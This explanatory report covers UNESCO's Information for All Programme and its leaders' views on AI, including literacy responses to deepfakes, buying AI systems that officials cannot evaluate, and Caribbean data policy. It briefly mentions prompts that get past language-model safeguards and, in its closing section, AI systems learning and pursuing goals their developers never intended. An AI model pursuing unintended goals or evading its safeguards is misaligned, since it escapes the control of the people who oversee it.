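Regional events accompanied the 2025 conference. The report gives their number as eight in the summary and table of contents, but as nine in the chair's remarks. The event in Jamaica was for older people, and the one in South Africa dealt with harmful content online.

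The seventh conference, in September 2026, addressed who would take part in the AI future and who would be left behind. It drew 485 viewers and attendees from 105 countries and territories, according to Jamaica Observer's *Whose AI future?* (2026). That is a wide reach for a three-hour event, but an average of fewer than five people per country or territory. The conference concerned people who have trouble getting online, and many of them could not have watched it because it was held online.

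### Literacy as a response to generated content

Winston Ng, a high school student in Singapore, gave a talk at the 2023 conference as a deepfake, an AI-generated video that imitates a real person. The talk ended with a walkthrough of the software involved. Ng recommended better detection, education and regulation, and UNESCO has put much of its effort into education.

UNESCO as a whole, rather than IFAP, does most of this work. UNESCO's media and information literacy curriculum extends information literacy skills to media content. Its policy brief on generative AI, *User empowerment through Media and Information Literacy responses*, proposes teaching AI literacy as part of this wider subject, so that teachers and librarians can build on what they already know. IFAP contributes less, mainly through its information literacy working group.

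The policy brief says users should know who owns AI systems and why, be able to write good prompts and check sources, recognise their own preconceptions, report harmful content and oppose mass surveillance. It also suggests treating AI-generated material as a "tertiary" source, separate from primary and secondary ones, so that readers know what kind of evidence they have.

Therese San Diego Torres, a member of the working group, made a similar case at a conference in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia, in June 2026. According to the Asian Institute of Journalism and Communication (2026), which Torres heads, she said learners must ask whether information is accurate, who created it and how, what evidence it is based on and what biases it contains. They should also be willing to change their minds. Torres cited Philippine studies from 2025 in which students described their dependence on AI as "dishonest"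 and said it gave them a false sense of achievement. She wanted teachers to demonstrate basic skills such as research and writing before introducing AI tools.

Teaching people to ask where a video came from stays useful longer than teaching them to spot fakes, because the question still works when the video looks perfect. Odd-looking hands or a flat voice may give a deepfake away for a year or two, until the software improves. At AI4IA in 2025, Okan Bulut similarly argued that university lecturers should redesign their assessments instead of relying on detecting or banning AI.

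### The Khanty-Mansiysk conference

The June 2026 meeting was the eighth in a series that Russia holds as part of its work for IFAP, alongside an information technology forum. MGIMO AI Centre, part of a Moscow university, reports that the plenary session was about changes in information and communication "in the Era of Artificial Intelligence". The centre's director, Anna Abramova, spoke about the market for AI in the creative industries. Other subjects included AI regulation, digital sovereignty and linguistic diversity. Participants came from Russia, China, Pakistan, Italy, Ghana and elsewhere. Tatiana Murovana, a UNESCO education specialist and member of IFAP's information literacy group, moderated the session at which Torres spoke.

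AI had become central to the series by 2024, a year after Russia's statement to the IFAP Council left it out. The *Ugra Declaration 2024* lists AI first among its subjects and calls for AI literacy standards at all levels of education. It also warns that only a few countries can afford to develop advanced technologies, which gives those countries more power. Russia's IFAP committee organised the 2024 event with a library centre and the regional government, and about 150 experts from 41 countries took part. The declaration is the work of the participants, so it does not commit the other governments on the Council.

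### Who should bear the burden?

Literacy programmes can shift the burden of dealing with AI from developers to the public. When a company releases a tool that makes convincing fakes in seconds, millions of people have to spend time checking what they see, which is hardest for those with little schooling or free time. UNESCO's policy brief is open to this criticism because it matches almost every risk with something that users should learn. For existential risk, its response is to emphasise "self- and co-management" and take stock of misaligned values, for example on gender equality, but no user skill would stop a system that its developers could not control.

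The policy brief responds that literacy should accompany regulation. It calls for accountability, AI systems whose workings people can understand, and a role for users' representatives in making the rules, and it describes government regulators as "woefully underprepared". Citizens who understand AI are better able to complain, seek redress and notice when a company breaks its promises. The brief also cites research showing that special prompts can get past the safeguards on language models, so some harmful content will reach people however strict the law is.

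This is a good argument for teaching literacy, but it leaves open how much of the work companies should do. Some AI4IA speakers want companies to do more. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of media at the London School of Economics, opposed banning tools such as ChatGPT before exploring their educational uses, but wanted designers to build children's rights into AI from the start. A 2025 discussion covered a Danish proposal to use copyright law to protect people's faces and voices from realistic imitation. The proposal deals with spreading harmful deepfakes but not making them, which raises the question of how quickly platforms must take them down. A government that funds literacy lessons without also imposing duties of this kind leaves the burden with the public.

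Literacy also helps least where information is scarcest. A patient who doubts the ministry's chatbot can compare its answer with other sources in the national language. If she reads only the minority language, there may be nothing to compare it with, so the ministry has to get the answer right.

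## What the programme's leaders have said about AI

Dorothy Gordon, a Ghanaian development economist, chaired the IFAP Council from 2018 to 2023, according to SDG Academy's *UNESCO Information for All Programme*. Before that, she ran the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT, which she had helped to found, for more than a decade. She gave the clearest account of her views on AI in a talk in Montréal on 28 May 2019, at the invitation of the president of Canada's International Development Research Centre. According to CORIM's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Development* (2019), the talk covered skills, data and regulation in several African countries, and whether African innovators could meet the continent's demand for "human-centred" AI.

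Gordon was hopeful about what AI could do for developing countries and wanted governments to cooperate on using it responsibly. But she had seen how earlier technologies fared in many of them. According to AI4D's *UNESCO's Dorothy Gordon*, she warned of "decision-makers with no ability to judge whether the technology they're being sold" will deliver.

### Buying what you cannot judge

Gordon made the point in one sentence. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

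1. Governments in developing countries get much of their new technology from outside sellers.
2. A seller profits from the sale whether or not the product works later, so its assurances are weak evidence.
3. The officials who approve the purchase cannot check those assurances.
4. Some governments will therefore pay for systems that fail, and will find out only once people depend on them.

Gordon explicitly states only the third step. The second is the easiest to weaken, since a government can refuse to pay until the product has passed a trial. But somebody has to design the trial, so the third step still applies.

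AI makes that step harder than it was with older technology. Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a phone app that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs. The seller reports 95% accuracy, measured on clear pictures from large farms on another continent. The app may do much worse with local varieties and cheap cameras, and the ministry would not discover this from a sales demonstration.

Independent testing is the most direct answer. Before the ministry pays, agronomists could photograph a few hundred local plants, diagnose them by hand and compare the app's diagnoses with their own. They could do this without understanding how the model works, but they would need to repeat the test whenever the seller updated the app, and they would probably miss any fault they had not thought to look for. The ministry also needs a few staff who know what to ask for. Small countries struggle to pay such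 staff, so several countries might share a testing unit.

Gordon has long favoured open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. ICEGOV's *Dorothy Gordon* describes her as an advocate of local innovation built on such software. With an open model, the ministry could run tests without the seller's permission and hire local developers to adapt the app to cassava or yams. It would need the trained model as well as the code, and preferably a description of the training data, because an AI system's behaviour depends mostly on what the model learned in training.

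None of this helps if officials knowingly buy a poor product because a minister wants something to launch or because someone has paid them. Publishing the test results might help. India Education Diary reported that in March 2020 Gordon told the Council, in remarks about IFAP's work generally, that "we must focus at the country level". That is sound advice for AI, since national ministries sign most of these contracts.

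### The chair after Gordon

Pablo Miguel Medina Jimenez was chair by June 2024, when EuroDIG's *UNESCO IFAP Session* (2024) listed a five-minute video message from him at a European meeting on internet governance. He probably took over in 2023 and may have served until the Council's elections in December 2025. The session launched a coalition to measure digital inclusion, and one of its aims was to promote monitoring of AI and quantum technology so that governments could base policy on evidence. The session listing does not include Medina Jimenez's own views on AI. It names Viktoriia Romaniuk, of the Mohyla School of Journalism, as chair of the ethics working group, so Yves Poullet had apparently left that post by then.

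### Green on data and imported systems

Cordel Green has said much more about AI in public than any of the chairs. He joined the Bureau in 2020 to represent Latin America and the Caribbean. Aspen Digital's undated biography, *Cordel Green*, describes his vice-chairmanship in the past tense but lists him as the current chair of the accessibility group. His main job is running the commission that regulates Jamaican radio, television and cable.

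In June 2021 Green took part in a panel that appears in Carnegie Council's *Ethics, Equality, & AI in the Caribbean* (2021). He called it "flatly wrong" to think that AI was beyond the region's reach, and said the real question was whether Caribbean people would invent it or only consume it. He complained that aid donors gave little priority to AI skills and that global trade and human rights arrangements did not favour the Caribbean, and he wanted an equitable international framework. In a snap poll that Green admitted was unscientific, only 12% of Caribbean businesses used AI. Another panellist, the technologist Erica Simmons, said the region also lacked computing power.

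Green's main proposal was that Caribbean countries act together as a "data bloc". He compared data to oil and argued that the EU's data protection law, which he supported on human rights grounds, is also a trade tool that protects Europe's supply of data. He conceded that the Caribbean could never match the EU's influence abroad.

A large company that cannot get Caribbean data can train its model without it, which may leave Caribbean users with a system that works poorly for them. The bloc would have the most bargaining power over material that is hard to find elsewhere, such as creole speech or national archives. Simmons suggested that the islands learn to package and license such records.

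The panel also discussed predictive policing. Stacey Russell, a Barbadian media specialist, described how police in Pasco County, Florida, came to search a teenager's room one evening because an algorithm had marked him as a likely offender. The teenager was on probation for stealing motorised bicycles. Russell said the county had targeted about 1,000 people in five years, a tenth of them under 18. Green replied that after slavery and colonisation, Caribbean people would not trust algorithms that others had designed with their own biases. He said he would be "far more comfortable" with a system built in the region for policing and the courts.

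Gordon and Green both worry about imported technology. Gordon is concerned with whether it works, while Green also cares whose assumptions are built into it, so he could object to a policing model even if it predicted arrests accurately. Building the system at home would not resolve that concern, since a model trained on Caribbean arrest records would reproduce the habits of Caribbean police. Green came close to saying this when he discussed violence against women. He doubted that technology would solve the problem and said that society's biases would end up in whatever it built. Simmons preferred to leave policing for later and start with less contentious work, such as the paperwork behind Jamaica's backlog of bail hearings. That seems the better order, as long as a judge still makes the decision on bail.

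### Dignity and moral literacy

Green bases his view of AI on human dignity. In *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for the ethics group's first conference, Green (2022) took the idea from the Recommendation, which defines dignity as the equal worth of each human being. He treated privacy as a condition of dignity, because people under constant observation have less autonomy. He also asked whether "explainability" presumes digital literacy. It largely does. If a bank explains why its model refused a loan, a customer who cannot follow the explanation is no better off.

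His recommendations went further than the Recommendation. He proposed a human right to digital, media and information literacy, new "neuro-rights" such as mental privacy, and a ban on "data colonialism". Some of the governments that negotiated the Recommendation a year earlier had not wanted to add to the rights in the Universal Declaration, so they would presumably have resisted the literacy right and the neuro-rights.

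Dignity is a good reason to refuse some uses of AI even when they are efficient, but it is less helpful for deciding between two choices that both affect dignity. A hotel that buys machines for its heaviest laundry work spares its staff an exhausting job but may also put some of them out of work. Jamaica Observer's *Do not automate away people* (2024) quotes Green's advice to the tourism industry to keep job losses to a minimum and use technology to support workers, particularly "those at the bottom and those who do onerous work". The hotel can learn from this whose interests to consider first, but not what to do if the machines make half the laundry staff redundant.

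In his remarks on the 2025 AI4IA conference, which Souza Meyerholz and Klazar include in their report, Green called for "moral literacy" alongside digital literacy. He said people should learn to use AI without losing their sense of self, empathy and community. For a teenager who knows how to clone a classmate's voice, moral literacy would mean understanding what the clone could do to the classmate, and not making it. Green did not say how schools should teach this or how anyone would know that it had worked. He also said that the people AI affects most must have a voice in shaping it.

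Two years earlier he had put more of the responsibility on developers. According to a one-sentence summary of his talk in UNESCO's report on the 2023 conference, he said that developers should encode human-centric values into the design of AI systems. They would first have to decide whose values to use, and Green's comments on Caribbean solutions suggest that he would not leave the choice to companies in California. They would then have to train the system to act on those values, and it may learn something else, as in the example of the welfare agency.

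### What Green wants from governments

*Don't drop the AI ball* (Dunkley-Willis, 2023) reports that in June 2023 Green said Jamaica urgently needed legislation on AI and must not repeat the mistakes it had made with social media. By February 2025 he was worried that some countries were retreating from regulation. His opinion piece, *A New Era of Trust and Safety* (Village Voice News, 2025), proposes a mixture of measures, mainly for developing countries. It says governments should write "moderate" rules that suit their own culture and require transparency as far as practicable. They should encourage companies to regulate themselves, provided the companies are open and accountable to the public, and let them test new products under supervision. They should also teach digital and media literacy from the first years of school.

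Green also criticised technology companies for handing the moderation of online content to users. This approach depends on users being digitally literate, agreeing on values and trusting institutions, none of which he thought could be assumed. He found Meta's plan to rely more on machines for moderation "unsettling" too. Green wants a great deal of literacy teaching, but he accepts that companies have duties that educated users cannot take over.

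Self-regulation is the weak part of the proposal. Green cited a UN figure that 70% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean distrust their government, and he plainly does not trust the large technology companies much either. Somebody still has to check that a company has kept its promises. Gordon's problem recurs here if the regulator lacks the expertise to check and must rely on the company's word.

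### The secretaries and the current chair

The programme's secretaries have spoken about AI in more general terms. Marielza Oliveira, secretary in 2023, told that year's AI4IA conference that AI could be transformative in building inclusive knowledge societies. She thought that open data, ethical frameworks and wide discussion would help its benefits reach everyone. The summary of her speech contains little about AI's risks, apart from the reference to human rights in her description of the Strategic Plan.

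Guilherme Canela, her successor, told delegates in May 2026 that IFAP was well placed to guide governments in following the Global Digital Compact and the WSIS+20 review. Digital Watch reports that he stressed digital public goods, human rights and inclusive development, but attributes no position on AI to him. He also spoke at the session covered in Digital Watch's *WS #110 AI Innovation Responsible Development Ethical Imperatives*, where participants looked for shared values and favoured "human-centric approaches". This describes the panel as a whole, so it is only slight evidence of what Canela thinks.

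Salih Abdullah, the current chair, said at the May meeting that the programme's 25th anniversary was a chance to strengthen its role in policy dialogue and "standard-setting in the digital era". Abdullah did not say whether this included standards for AI. If it does, the goal is ambitious, because other parts of UNESCO prepared the Recommendation and lead the work of applying it.

### Whose views are these?

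None of the Council's known decisions adopts Gordon's or Green's ideas. Gordon appeared in Montréal under her IFAP title, but she was giving a public lecture. Green signed his 2025 article as head of the Broadcasting Commission and listed his IFAP posts among his "other affiliations". That September, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union also appointed him to its AI task force, according to Our Today's *Jamaica's Cordel Green appointed to recently established Caribbean AI Task Force* (2025). His call for neuro-rights is therefore best read as the opinion of an experienced regulator, not as evidence of what the 22 member states think.

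The secretaries are UNESCO officials and can be expected to keep to what member states have already agreed, which may be why they sound so cautious. Oliveira called on "all stakeholders" to take part and Canela wanted IFAP to guide governments. Hardly any government would object to either. Gordon and Green were freer to say who was failing. Gordon blamed the officials who buy technology, and saw the first harm as wasted money and services that do not work. Green blamed donors, technology companies and slow legislators, and was more concerned about people losing their data, jobs and privacy.

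### Loss of control

None of these statements deals with how people would keep control of an AI system more capable than they are. Green comes closest. His 2022 slides refer to "super-intelligent machines", and his 2025 article compares AI to a new "technological species" living among humans. But he fears that close contact with such machines will undermine the idea of being human and the rights that depend on it. In the article he also warns that AI combined with neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the brain, could intrude on people's thoughts, and he calls for a new "jurisprudence of the mind". That danger concerns people's control over themselves, and an AI system could pursue a goal its developers never intended without intruding on anyone's thoughts.

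Gordon's warning that buyers cannot judge what they are sold is more useful here, although she was talking about ordinary purchases. The sellers of the most capable AI systems may be unable to judge them either, because developers cannot yet reliably tell what goals a model has learned. Public expertise and independent testing then matter even more. Open source also becomes a harder question, because outside researchers can study an open model closely, but if they find that it is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.
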